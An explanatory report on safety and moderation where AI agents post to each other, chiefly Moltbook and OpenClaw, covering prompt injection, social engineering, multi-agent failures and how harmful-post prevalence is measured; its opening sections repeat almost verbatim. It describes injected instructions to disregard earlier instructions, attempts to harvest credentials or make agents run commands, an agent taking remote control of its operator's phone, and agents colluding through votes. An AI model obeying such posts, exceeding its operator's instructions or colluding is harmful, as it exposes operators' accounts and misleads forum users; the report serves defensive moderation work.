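# AI agents talking to each other in public: safety problems and moderation

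## How shared spaces differ from one-to-one chatbots

Since early 2026, AI agents have been posting, replying and voting in large numbers in online spaces where other agents, and sometimes people, read what they write. An agent here is a language model inside software that lets it act repeatedly, use tools and keep memory without a prompt for each step. Its operator is the person or organisation that sets it up and instructs it. The platform is the service that hosts the shared space and can admit, limit or remove accounts. Moderation means keeping that space usable and safe. Most safety practice for language models developed around a simpler arrangement, in which one person types to one model and reads the answer. Agents in a shared space get much of their input from strangers, and what they write becomes input for other agents, some of which can access a person's email.

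Shared spaces fall into three kinds. On an agent-only forum, agents post and people can only read; Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is the best-known example. On a mixed chat server, such as a Discord server or a Slack workspace, people and agents write in the same channels, and a person may end up giving orders to a colleague's agent. The third kind is ordinary sites built for people, such as discussion forums and code-sharing sites, where agents use accounts whose rules assume a human author. Members of these sites never agreed to deal with agents. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that agents have also used message boards nobody had approved.

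### Moltbook and OpenClaw

Chirper, a social network that opened in 2023, let people describe a character, which a language model then played on its own, posting among other AI characters. Those characters could do little outside the site, but the agents that joined Moltbook in 2026 had access to their operators' files, accounts and tools.

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026. It is modeled on Reddit. Agents start threads in topic groups called submolts, comment on one another's posts, and vote posts up or down. The rules allow people only to read, but doubts about who really writes the posts began in the first week. Schlicht has said he wrote none of the code and had an AI assistant build the site.

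Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, a free, open-source personal assistant that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published under another name in November 2025. It runs on the operator's own machine, sends text to an outside language model such as Claude or a GPT model, and takes instructions through a messaging app such as Signal or Telegram. Operators can give an agent new abilities by adding skills, which are files of instructions or code. Moltbook also spread through a skill, as the programmer Simon Willison explained in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (2026), two days after the site's launch. An operator sends the agent a link to the skill, and the agent reads the file and signs itself up.

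The site grew fast, but its headline counts need careful reading. Willison's screenshot of 30 January showed 32,912 agents and 3,130 posts, about one post for every ten agents. According to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'*, Moltbook claimed roughly 2.8 million registered agents, 2 million posts and 13 million comments by the time Meta bought it. Meta confirmed the purchase on 10 March 2026, and Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI research division. In June the site's own counter showed 2,895,874 registered agents. Human operators had confirmed only 206,839 of these accounts, about 7%, as their own, and this report calls them claimed accounts.

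## How shared spaces differ from one-to-one chatbots

Since early 2026, AI agents have been posting, replying and voting in large numbers in online spaces where other agents, and sometimes people, read what they write. An agent here is a language model inside software that lets it act repeatedly, use tools and keep memory without a prompt for each step. Its operator is the person or organisation that sets it up and instructs it. The platform is the service that hosts the shared space and can admit, limit or remove accounts. Moderation is the work of keeping that space usable and safe. Most safety practice for language models developed around one person typing to one model and reading the answer. In a shared space, agents take much of their input from strangers, and what they write becomes input for other agents, some of which have access to a person's email.

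Shared spaces fall into three kinds. On an agent-only forum, agents post and people only read; Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is the best-known example. On a mixed chat server, such as a Discord server or a Slack workspace, people and agents write in the same channels, and a person may end up giving orders to a colleague's agent. The third kind is ordinary sites built for people, such as discussion forums and code-sharing sites, where agents use accounts whose rules assume a human author. The members of those sites never agreed to deal with agents. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that agents have also used message boards that nobody had approved (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026).

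### Moltbook and OpenClaw

Chirper, a network that opened in 2023, let people describe a character, and a language model then posted as that character alongside other AI characters. These characters could do little outside the site, whereas the agents that joined Moltbook in 2026 already had access to their operators' files, accounts and tools.

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026. Its design follows Reddit's. Agents start threads in topic groups called submolts, comment on one another's posts, and vote posts up or down. The rules allow people only to read, though doubts about who really writes the posts began in the first week. Schlicht has said he wrote none of the code and had an AI assistant build the site.

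Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, a free, open-source personal assistant that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published under another name in November 2025. It runs on the operator's own machine, sends text to an outside language model such as Claude or one of the GPT models, and receives instructions through a messaging app such as Signal or Telegram. Operators can give an agent new abilities by adding skills, which are files of instructions or code. Two days after Moltbook launched, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) explained in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* that it spread through a skill too. An operator sends the agent a link to the skill, and the agent reads the file and signs itself up.

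The site grew fast, and its headline counts should be read with care. Willison's screenshot of 30 January showed 32,912 agents and 3,130 posts, or about one post for every ten agents. According to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'*, Moltbook claimed roughly 2.8 million registered agents, 2 million posts and 13 million comments by the time Meta bought it. Meta confirmed the purchase on 10 March 2026, and Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI research division. In June the site's own counter showed 2,895,874 registered agents. Only 206,839 of them, about 7%, were claimed, meaning that a human operator had confirmed the account as their own.

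*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia et al., 2026) reports a similar order of magnitude from the posts themselves: about 185,000 active agents had written over 4 million posts and 19 million comments. Activity was heavy-tailed, with a small share of accounts producing much of the content, and attention to a post faded with time much as it does on human forums. Unlike on human forums, upvotes grew less than proportionally with the size of a discussion. Moderators can expect a few accounts to matter most, as on human forums, but this resemblance reveals little about how the posts come about, since quite different processes can produce the same patterns. Moltbook was still running under Meta in late 2026, with new terms of use, and the database exposed in its first week had long since been patched.

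### One check-in, step by step

A check-in is an agent's scheduled visit to a platform to read, reply and post. The agent must join the platform before its first check-in. Under version 1.7.0 of Moltbook's skill for agents, the agent registers a name and description, then receives a link for its human and a secret key that it must include in every later request. The account becomes active after the human follows the link and posts a verification message on X.

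From then on, a timer prompts the agent. In April 2026, OpenClaw woke an agent every 30 minutes by default and had it read a short checklist of recurring tasks. Moltbook asks agents to add an entry to that checklist saying that, if at least four hours have passed since the last visit, the agent should fetch a page of instructions from Moltbook, follow it, and record the time. An agent with both settings wakes 48 times a day and visits Moltbook at most six times.

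The visit starts with a request for the feed, which in Moltbook's example returns 25 posts. Six visits a day bring in up to 150 posts, nearly all by strangers. Later skills combine these requests, and Implexa's *cp8 moltbook* opens each check-in with a single call to a dashboard. Agents can also exchange direct messages, according to the notes in Glama's *Moltbook*, and a person browsing the public feed does not see them.

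Next the posts enter the agent's context, the text that the model processes in one go, and much of the safety problem starts there. By default, OpenClaw ran the check-in inside the agent's main session, the running conversation in which the operator gives orders, so the context contained strangers' posts together with the operator's instructions and private history. OpenClaw estimated that history at around 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) per run, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 for a check-in in a fresh session. It offered the fresh session as an option and recommended it mainly to save money, but it also keeps the operator's past conversations out of the context when the agent reads strangers' posts.

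An agent "decides" only in the sense that the model produces a next step from that context, which may be a reply, a new post, a vote, a follow, or nothing. The platform's own text also influences that step. In its instructions, Moltbook urges agents to keep showing up, warns them against following other accounts freely, and encourages them to welcome newcomers. After each successful upvote, it returns the author's name and a suggestion about following them. If the model produces a post, the software sends it to Moltbook with the agent's key, and other agents pick it up at their next check-ins.

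An agent may keep some of what it read after the visit ends. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, an agent remembers only what it saves to disk as plain text files. A claim or instruction that the agent copies from a post into those files can therefore reappear weeks later, after a moderator has deleted the post. OpenClaw now keeps files it has recorded as untrusted out of automatic memory, but this protection depends on the software correctly tracking where each file came from.

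Whether the operator hears about any of this depends on settings. Under the April default, the check-in ran but sent the operator nothing. By November 2026, OpenClaw had replaced the old timer with ordinary scheduled jobs, according to its *Heartbeat migration*. The default check still ran every 30 minutes in the main conversation, but it reported to the operator by direct message. An agent can still end a check without sending a message when the model identifies nothing worth reporting, so the operator isn't told about errors the model classifies as routine.

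On Moltbook, a check on ownership can stop an agent from writing without stopping strangers' posts from reaching it. In a demonstration log from the software vendor ChatBotKit, an agent fetched the latest instructions, then read its credentials and 25 posts, many of them about whether agents think or only generate text that resembles thought. It then tried to vote, post and follow, but Moltbook refused every attempt because the owner had not yet verified an email address and connected an X account.

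### The comparison with one-to-one chat

| | One-to-one chat | Agent in a shared space |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the input | The user, plus any page or file the user brings in | Mostly other people's agents, plus the platform and the operator |
| Who reads the output | The user | Other agents, and anyone who browses the site |
| What persists | The conversation and any saved preferences | Public posts and votes, and notes on the agent's disk |
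| Which tools are within reach | Usually a few that the chat provider runs | Whatever the operator has connected: files, email, messaging, sometimes a command line |
| Who notices an error | The user, often at once | Perhaps nobody, and another agent may build on it |

Shared spaces differ from one-to-one chatbots in degree. Many chatbots now search the web and keep memories, and a chatbot that summarises a hostile web page faces the same danger as an agent that reads a hostile post. In a shared space, however, the exposure is repeated, the audience is made up of machines, and no user is present when an agent reads a post.

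A Moltbook post that Willison collected illustrates the row on tools. In it, an agent described gaining remote control of its operator's Android phone, including opening apps and scrolling through videos, and linked to a setup guide. Willison found the guide useful. Any other agent with a command line could have read the post and tried the same thing without its operator asking it to.

OpenClaw's stated security design assumes a personal assistant with one trusted operator. The project does not claim to protect mutually hostile users who share one agent, and it advises operators with such users to run separate installations with separate credentials. A mixed chat server easily creates the situation this design does not cover, because everyone who can message the agent can try to steer the same tools.

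### Prompt injection and social engineering

Prompt injection is text placed in what an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Security researchers call it indirect prompt injection when the text arrives in a web page, an email or a post, and TechRadar reports that two security firms identified Moltbook as a channel for it. Agents are vulnerable because the model receives the operator's instructions and a stranger's words as one sequence of text, and has to infer from wording and position which parts it should follow as instructions. It usually infers correctly. In January 2026, Willison judged that the newest models had become better at recognising and refusing malicious instructions but were still far from guaranteed to do so.

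OpenClaw warns operators that mail, documents and web content can carry injected instructions even when they arrive through a system the operator controls, and that weaker models raise the risk. On Moltbook, content is even harder to separate from instructions, because agents join the site and begin each check-in by following text from the web. Willison pointed out that anyone who took over moltbook.com could change what a whole population of agents fetches and follows every four hours, and moderators would have no harmful post to remove.

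Social engineering is persuading an agent or a person, by argument or pretence, to do something harmful. A familiar example is a message that claims to come from a site's staff and asks for a password. Prompt injection succeeds when the model mistakes a stranger's text for an order, but social engineering can succeed even when the model correctly identifies the text as somebody else's words. Those words offer a false reason to act, such as an invented emergency or a claim that every other agent has already complied. Software that marks posts as untrusted helps against injection but much less against social engineering, since an agent on a discussion forum is there to weigh what others write. A single post can combine both, and people who read the forum can also be deceived.

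### How well-behaved models fail in groups

Things can go wrong without either attack. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, observes that developers test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. It argues that agents faithful to their own operators can still come into conflict when those operators want different things, and that errors tolerable in one system can compound across a network.

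In one of their experiments, agents that each followed a workable rule failed when they had to act together. The team trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on rules, attributed to India, under which they pull to the left. A third model described traffic scenes to both, and each then chose an action. Copies without the special training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations (5%), while the specialised pair failed in 31 of 40 (77.5%). Each model was following a convention that works where everyone shares it. The models are old and the experimenters created the clash on purpose, so the figure doesn't estimate how often agents clash in practice. But the experiment shows that testing each agent alone could have missed the fault.

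In a shared space, many agents can read the same post. Suppose that a post leads one agent in a thousand to do something harmful, a risk that a single operator might reasonably accept. If a thousand agents read it and err independently, the chance that at least one of them acts on it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. But agents that share an underlying model do not err independently. In the extreme case where all thousand respond alike, the chance of any harm is only one in a thousand, but all thousand agents then cause harm at once. The expected number of failures is one in both cases. A moderator who has prepared for frequent small failures may be badly placed to handle a rare, large one. Hammond and colleagues list such correlated failures among the dangers of networks whose members are too similar.

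Threads also lack the correction that a user may supply in ordinary chat by objecting when an agent says something false. If an agent posts a false claim on a forum, a second agent may repeat it in good faith, and a third then reads two accounts that appear to agree. Every reply might still pass a check for politeness, relevance and harmlessness.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort group failures by the agents' goals and whether anyone wants them to cooperate. Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but choose actions that don't work together, as in the driving experiment. On a forum, forty agents might answer one request for help with forty incompatible sets of steps.

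The report uses "conflict" broadly for cases where agents' goals differ but overlap. The term covers any outcome in which some agent could have done better without making another worse off, so it includes wasted shared resources as well as open hostility. The report's main evidence is the GovSim benchmark, in which 15 language models managed a shared fishery, a pasture and a pollution problem. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. In games of this type, once one agent takes too much, the others tend to take more in response. These were 2024 models in a simplified game, and newer ones may do better. A forum has the same structure because readers' attention is a shared resource. Each agent gains a little by posting more, but the feed gets worse for everybody.

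Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, usually secret and at someone else's expense. The report's real-world example is German petrol stations, where adoption of price-setting algorithms from 2017 raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. These algorithms were not language models, and programs like them can learn to keep prices high without exchanging messages or being designed to do so. The equivalent on a forum would be a group of agents that reliably vote for one another, and a moderator who searched their posts for an agreement might find none.

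Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as models get better at communicating and at predicting one another. But they warn that conflict and collusion may get worse as models become more capable, because these problems come from the agents' goals rather than a lack of skill.

Prompt injection doesn't fit neatly into any of the three types, because an injected agent is no longer pursuing its own goal competently. The report covers such weaknesses under seven risk factors that can contribute to any kind of failure: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (capabilities or goals that appear only in the group), and multi-agent security. Several are easy to find on a voting forum. For instance, upvotes create selection pressure because operators who like attention will keep the agents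 and instructions that attract it. The report appeared almost a year before Moltbook opened and draws on simulations, markets and military exercises, so it lists mechanisms for a moderator to look for but doesn't say how often to expect them.

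## Measuring how much harmful content agents post

Moderators need to know how often groups of agents fail as well as how, because rules written without that information may target the wrong problem. They need an estimate of prevalence, the share of all posts that are harmful under a stated definition. To produce one, researchers define harm, sample posts, label them, check the labels, and correct for the errors they find. Three groups of researchers measured prevalence in Moltbook's first weeks, and their best-known figures range from 18% to 29%. Most of that gap comes from differences in their definitions, and two of the figures are close partly by coincidence.

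### What counts as harmful

In *Humans welcome to observe*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 44,376 of the posts that Moltbook's public interface returned for the period up to 31 January 2026. They gave each post one of nine topics, from identity and technology to politics and spam, and one of five toxicity levels. Safe posts are ordinary discussion, and edgy posts contain irony, exaggeration or mild provocation that does no harm. The three higher levels are toxic (harassment, insults, hate speech), manipulative (fear appeals, demands for obedience and similar pressure) and malicious (scams, privacy leaks, instructions for abuse). Together, these three levels make up 18.6% of the analysed posts.

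In the same data, 27% of posts are not labeled safe. Nearly a third of those are labeled edgy, a level that Jiang and colleagues define as harmless, but *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) cites the full 27% as the share of harmful posts.

The security firm 10a Labs (2026), in *When Agents Talk*, used almost the same categories but without the edgy level. It classified 228,684 posts from more than 39,500 accounts, dated 28 January to 13 February, and put 18.28% of them in the toxic, manipulative or malicious groups. The report's "74 classes" of malicious behaviour cover only the malicious group, which holds 3,378 posts, or 1.48% of the total. 10a Labs grouped those posts by similarity of meaning and found, among other things, attempts to collect credentials, to get agents to run commands on their operators' machines, and to install untrusted skills. The largest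 class, a trading-signal scam, made up about 6% of the malicious posts and came from two accounts. The number of classes therefore shows how varied the malicious posts were, but is a poor guide to how many agents wrote them.

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents talk about rather than how much harmful content they post. Its data cover 27,269 agents, 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments over nine days, from 28 January to 5 February. A search for keywords in six broad categories, including security, consciousness, ethics and defence against attacks, found at least one match in 28.7% of posts. This figure includes posts in which an agent warns others about a scam or wonders whether it is conscious, so a forum full of careful security advice would score high on it.

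A second, narrower search in the same study looked for wording typical of attacks, which comes closer to measuring harm. It found 15,915 instances. Zhang and colleagues put these at about 4% of all content, though dividing by the total number of posts and comments gives 3.3%. Of the instances, 61.5% were "API injection" (presumably text containing commands for a site's programming interface), 31.9% were social engineering, and 3.7% were prompt injection. The study concludes that social engineering "far outperforms" prompt injection, but a pattern search counts attempts without showing which ones worked.

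The ranking of categories also depends on the list of patterns. Prompt injection's 3.7% share is about 590 instances, but a separate scan of the same posts and comments, reported in an appendix, found 5,105 attempts to manipulate agents. These included phrases telling an agent to disregard its earlier instructions, which most people would call prompt injection. If all 5,105 counted as prompt injection, it would be about as common as social engineering. Keywords can also produce more obvious false matches. Cryptocurrency terms matched 55.5% of posts, largely because the list included "molt", which is part of the platform's own name.

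Platforms whose agents have access to email and files should report the malicious share of posts separately. An insult does little to an agent, but one successful request for a credential can expose its operator. The two comparable studies also agree most closely on the malicious share, at 1.43% and 1.48%. If malicious posts were counted together with the much larger number of rude or pushy ones, they could double without noticeably changing the total.

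### Drawing the sample

Moltbook changed so quickly that a difference of a few days in when studies collected their data can affect their results. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks made up about 20% of content on the second day, when the site had very few posts, and about 4% soon afterwards. Jiang and colleagues' data end on 31 January, when agents wrote 37,420 posts, more than five times as many as the day before.

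Between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC that day, 4,995 posts were harmful, which was 66.71% of all posts in that hour and about 61% of the harmful posts in the whole data set. Without that hour, the harmful share falls from 18.6% to about 8.8%, close to the 9.85% average that Jiang and colleagues report for hours with 1,000 to 5,000 posts.

10a Labs found that at 16:06 an account called Hackerclaw posted 4,999 copies of a slogan in one minute. Hackerclaw and a second account, probably run by the same operator, produced 7,179 posts in two campaigns that day. Removing those posts from the firm's own, much larger sample lowers the share flagged as harmful from 18.28% to about 15.6%, assuming its classifier had flagged them all. So one operator's burst distorts the figures from both samples, but by very different amounts.

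A measure of what the site carried should include all 4,999 copies of the slogan in the burst, but a measure of how often agents turn harmful in ordinary use should count them as one event. It makes sense to publish both a figure for all posts and one that counts near-duplicates from the same account once.

The choice of denominator matters just as much. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026) starts from 2,126,738 Moltbook posts and drops 449,161 of them, about a fifth, as automated traffic, mostly posts that create or record crypto tokens. If none of the dropped posts were harmful, removing them would raise a harmful share of 15% to 19%. The filter removes five named channels and any other channel with fewer than one comment per twenty posts. This suits a study of conversation, but a moderator who used the same filter would also discard every scam channel that nobody answered.

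#### How many posts to read

For the posts they labelled by hand, Jiang and colleagues used the textbook formula for a 95% confidence level and a margin of five percentage points either way:

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 384

After a small adjustment for the finite number of posts, this gives a sample of 381 posts, which is adequate for a common category but too small for a rare one. At a prevalence of 1.43%, a random sample of that size contains about five malicious posts. A moderator would have to read roughly 7,000 posts to collect a hundred malicious ones.

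Pinterest's measurement system offers a way around this. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company samples posts, favouring those that people saw often and those that an existing safety model rates as risky. It then weights each sampled post in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so a post that was ten times as likely to be selected gets a tenth of the weight. This keeps the estimate unbiased. Every post must have some chance of selection, even if the safety model rates it as harmless, because otherwise the sample can't reveal what the model misses. In three policy areas, this method raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 for the same labelling budget.

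#### Counting posts or counting readers

Dobi and colleagues also define prevalence as the share of all views that went to violating content. By this measure, a harmful post that ten thousand accounts saw counts a thousand times as much as one that ten accounts saw. On an agent forum, the equivalent of a view is the platform sending a post to an agent at a check-in. Moltbook could log this, but outside researchers can't see it, and all three studies count posts or comments instead. The two measures could differ a good deal, since 55.1% of the posts in the nine-day data drew no comments.

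Votes are a poor substitute for view counts. The often-repeated finding that adversarial posts drew six times the engagement of normal posts refers to the mean score, which was 309.3 for adversarial posts and 51.3 for normal ones. For comments, the ratio was only 2.1. The mean score also depends heavily on a few posts, a problem that a median would have avoided. The four highest-scoring posts, all of which Zhang and colleagues class as social engineering, scored between about 586,000 and 731,000 each. If the adversarial mean includes them, they account for more than half of all the points that adversarial posts received, and without them the mean would be at most about 136.

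### Labelling the posts and checking the labels

People often disagree about how harmful a post is. In Jiang and colleagues' study, two of the researchers each labelled the same 100 posts and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They first scored 0.82 on topic but only 0.44 on toxicity, because the original definitions left much of the toxicity scale to personal judgement. After they discussed the disputed posts, rewrote the definitions and labelled again, agreement on toxicity rose to 0.75 on the same posts and 0.71 on the rest of the sample.

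GPT-5.2 then labelled the full set. It matched the human label on 91.86% of the 381 hand-labelled posts. A labeller that called every post safe would have scored roughly 73%, because about 73% of posts were safe. Accuracy also doesn't separate the two kinds of error, so a moderator needs both recall (the share of harmful posts that the labeller catches) and the false positive rate (the share of harmless posts that it wrongly flags).

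Hackerclaw's flood of posts is an unplanned test of how consistently the model labels content. Jiang and colleagues found a cluster of 4,535 nearly identical posts from that account, and the timing in *When Agents Talk* shows that almost all of the flood came in the peak hour. Yet in that hour, no topic label was given to more than about 3,160 posts, and no toxicity level to more than 3,987. The model must therefore have labeled some nearly identical posts differently. Moderators can run the same test deliberately by submitting copies of one post in a large batch and counting the different labels.

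10a Labs had its experts review about 400 posts and revise the classifier's prompts wherever they disagreed with it. Because those posts were used for tuning, they can't also give a fair measure of the classifier's errors, and the firm published no error rates. The firm says that disagreement was most common over manipulative posts and that this category may catch too much. Manipulative posts make up 70% of everything the classifier flagged, so most of the 18.28% figure comes from its least reliable label. The malicious category is more reliable because a cybersecurity specialist reviewed the posts that the classifier had put there. That review could remove false alarms, but it couldn't find malicious posts that the classifier had labeled benign.

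*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) applied the five-level scale to 2.49 million posts and comments using a third labelling method, which produced very different results.

| Level | Jiang and colleagues | 10a Labs | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 73.0% | 81.7% | 39.2% |
| Edgy | 8.4% | not used | 33.3% |
| Toxic | 10.4% | 3.7% | 3.1% |
| Manipulative | 6.7% | 12.9% | 17.3% |
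| Malicious | 1.4% | 1.5% | 7.2% |
| Three harmful levels | 18.6% | 18.3% | 27.6% |

The first two totals are nearly equal, but the toxic and manipulative shares within them differ in opposite directions. The similar totals therefore don't mean that one study confirms the other, especially since both data sets cover 28 to 31 January.

The third column includes comments and covers a longer period, both of which could raise the harmful share, but the method probably explains much of the difference. Zerhoudi and colleagues converted each text into a list of numbers that places it close to texts with similar meanings. They found 20 typical points for each level in a set of labelled posts, then gave every new text the level of the nearest point. Malicious posts are far rarer than safe ones but got the same number of points, which may lead the method to assign rare labels too often. It classed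 48% of items about economics as malicious, compared with 6% in the earlier study.

The starting labels are also doubtful. The team says two human experts labelled its 44,376 starting posts. Jiang and colleagues' data set has exactly the same number of posts, but people labelled only 381 of them and a model labelled the rest. If the two sets are the same, the team mistook a model's labels for expert judgement and extended them to two million items.

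### Correcting the flagged share

Once a moderator knows a labeller's error rates, a short calculation turns the flagged share into an estimate of the true one. Flagged posts come from two groups: harmful posts that the labeller caught, and harmless posts that it flagged by mistake. Write θ for true prevalence, r for recall and s for specificity, which is 1 minus the false positive rate. The flagged share p is then

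p = rθ + (1 − s)(1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + s − 1) / (r + s − 1)

True prevalence equals (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1). Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade text.

*When Agents Talk* reports that 18.28% of posts were flagged, or 1,828 in every 10,000. The table below starts from that figure and uses error rates invented for illustration.

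| Recall | Specificity | Harmful posts caught | Harmless posts flagged | Estimated true prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.95 | 1,411 | 417 | 16.6% |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 398 | 1,430 | 4.7% |
| 0.50 | 0.98 | 1,696 | 132 | 33.9% |

All three labellers would flag 18.28% of posts, but the true share of harmful posts differs in each row. For the first row, the estimate is (0.1828 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.1328 / 0.80 = 0.166. In the second row, specificity is ten percentage points lower and the estimate falls to less than a third of that. Harmless posts are so numerous that even a modest error rate among them produces more false flags than correct ones, and only 22% of the flagged posts in that row are harmful. The cautious labeller in the third row misses half of the harmful posts, so the true share is almost twice the flagged share.

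The correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses. Suppose a moderator measured them on 400 random posts and found the values in the first row. Sampling error in specificity alone would allow a true prevalence from about 14% to 19%. With the values in the second row, the range would be from below zero to about 9%. A negative estimate means that the assumed false positive rate is higher than the flagged share, so at least one of the inputs must be wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the estimate becomes unstable when the labeller does little better than chance, because the denominator is then small.

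*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives an example with measured error rates from scientific peer review. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of reviewers' comments made similar points. On 164 hand-labelled pairs, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs (a recall of 0.871) and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (a specificity of 0.968). To get a range, the researchers repeated the correction 10,000 times. Each time, they redrew the error rates at random within their uncertainty and redrew whole papers rather than single pairs, because pairs from the same paper resemble one another. On a forum, the equivalent is to redraw whole accounts. Treating Hackerclaw's 4,999 posts as independent observations would make the range far too narrow.

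The formula also assumes that the labeller errs at the same rate on all posts, which is almost certainly false on Moltbook. A classifier that over-flags manipulation will wrongly flag philosophical posts more often than bug reports. A moderator can estimate error rates separately for each large topic, correct each topic's share, and then combine the results, weighted by topic size. The posts used for checking must include some that the labeller passed as harmless, because reviewing only flagged posts measures how many flags were right but not recall, the share of harmful posts that the labeller caught.

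#### When harm is rare

When a harm is rare, false positives can account for much of its measured prevalence. In an example from Dobi and colleagues, one post in a thousand is harmful and the labeller wrongly flags one harmless post in a thousand. About half of all flags are then wrong, and the measured prevalence is nearly double the true one. Pinterest therefore tunes its labelling prompts mainly to limit false positives, while keeping recall above a set minimum.

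If specialists check every flag, as they did for the malicious posts in *When Agents Talk*, false positives mostly disappear and missed posts become the main error. The corrected share is then the confirmed share divided by recall. If recall were 0.5, for example, the confirmed 1.48% share of malicious posts would be corrected to about 3%.

A clean result also means little when recall is low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a language model that checked the work of customer-transaction agents and caught only about a fifth of the known types of fault. On one set of conversations it flagged nothing, and the formula can't estimate the true rate from zero flags. If the same checker flagged one case in ten, the true rate would be between 29% and 56%, which the paper gives only as an order of magnitude. A forum whose filter reports almost no harm should measure how much the filter misses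 before concluding that harm is rare.

### Repeating the measurement

A single estimate goes out of date quickly and is useful largely for comparison with later ones. Pinterest has measured prevalence daily for more than a year, using a language model for most of the labelling. Before launching a new measure, the company checks the model's labels against the majority label from three people. After launch, it sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers. Pinterest never uses labels from this system to remove posts. Keeping measurement separate from removal matters because a platform that evaluates its filter with the filter's own labels will count every harmful post the filter misses as harmless.

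User reports can't replace this work. At Pinterest, the prevalence of harmful content correlated only weakly with confirmed reports, and an agent-only forum may have no human readers to file them.

A small forum can't produce 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day in each policy area, as Pinterest does, but it may not need that many. If it labels 1,000 randomly chosen posts a week and about 10% are harmful, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way, before accounting for labelling errors or repeated posts from one account. That is precise enough to detect a rise to 15%, but not to 11%. Pooling several weeks of data narrows the margin but delays any warning.

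Absolute levels of harmful content remain hard to interpret without a human forum measured in the same way. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), a study of discussions of identity on Moltbook, identifies the lack of such a baseline as the biggest limit on generalising its findings. Running the same labeller over a few thousand posts from a comparable Reddit community would show whether 18% is unusual or typical of that labeller's results on argumentative text.

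Measurements from different dates may not be comparable if the labeller has changed. When a provider updates its model, the measured share of harmful posts can change suddenly even if the forum has not. Pinterest fixes the model version where it can, records the policy and prompt used for every label, and periodically relabels old samples after the rules change. When measured prevalence jumps, its staff rerun the labeller on the same posts and send the most influential ones to specialists before concluding that the site has changed.

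## Deciding who may join and checking who is behind an account

A moderator can count the harmful posts on a forum without knowing who put them there. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, for instance, did not independently confirm that every Moltbook account in its data was non-human. Admission checks are supposed to help, but they tend to conflate three questions: whether a machine wrote the post, which operator answers for it, and whether the agent's model chose the topic and wording without a person specifying them.

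An agent can write an account's posts while a person controls what gets published. In The Star's *What do AI chatbots discuss among themselves* (2026), a reporter describes running an agent called EveMolty on Moltbook for three days. The agent wrote every word with very little direction on topics, but a known person, the reporter, was responsible for the posts and approved each one before it went out. A forum that wants to keep people from posting would let EveMolty in, but a researcher studying how agents behave when left alone should probably exclude it.

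### What each check establishes

Moltbook and similar sites have four checks to choose from. None of them shows whether an agent chose its own words.

| Check | Did a machine write the post? | Who answers for it? | Usual way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key | No evidence | Only whoever registered the key, if the site knows them | A person runs the agent's commands by hand |
| Email confirmation and public claim post | No evidence | Whoever controls the email address and the X account | Throwaway accounts |
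| Reverse CAPTCHA | Some evidence that a model solved the puzzle | No evidence | A script or a person passes the puzzle to a model |
| Limit on accounts per operator | No evidence | No evidence beyond the claim it relies on | One person claims agents from several X accounts |

*aCAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) says that API keys, such as the one an agent receives when it registers, verify only possession of a credential, because a person, a simple script and an agent can all hold the same key. Moltbook's commands for posting and voting are intended for agents, but a person can also type them into a terminal, as the University of Melbourne's *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI* points out. Reece Rogers, a reporter for Wired, did this in February 2026 by copying the commands from the agents' instructions.

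Other forum members are unlikely to catch an impostor. In an account published on Slashdot, an information security professional posed as an agent on Moltbook, and the agents there didn't seem to notice. The professional's attempts at conversation mostly drew silence or spam, including requests for a cryptocurrency wallet.

#### Claimed accounts

An operator claims an agent by confirming an email address and posting on X, which gives the platform someone to contact and publicly links the agent to an X account. How useful that link is depends on the X account. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, a preprint on human influence over the site, Ning Li (2026) examined 18,651 X accounts that owned agents and found that 30.9% had no followers. Another 6.7% had names made of five letters and eight digits, a pattern typical of automated account creation. Some of those owners are surely ordinary people who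 only read X. But an operator who claimed an agent from an empty account loses very little if a moderator bans them, and can return under another name.

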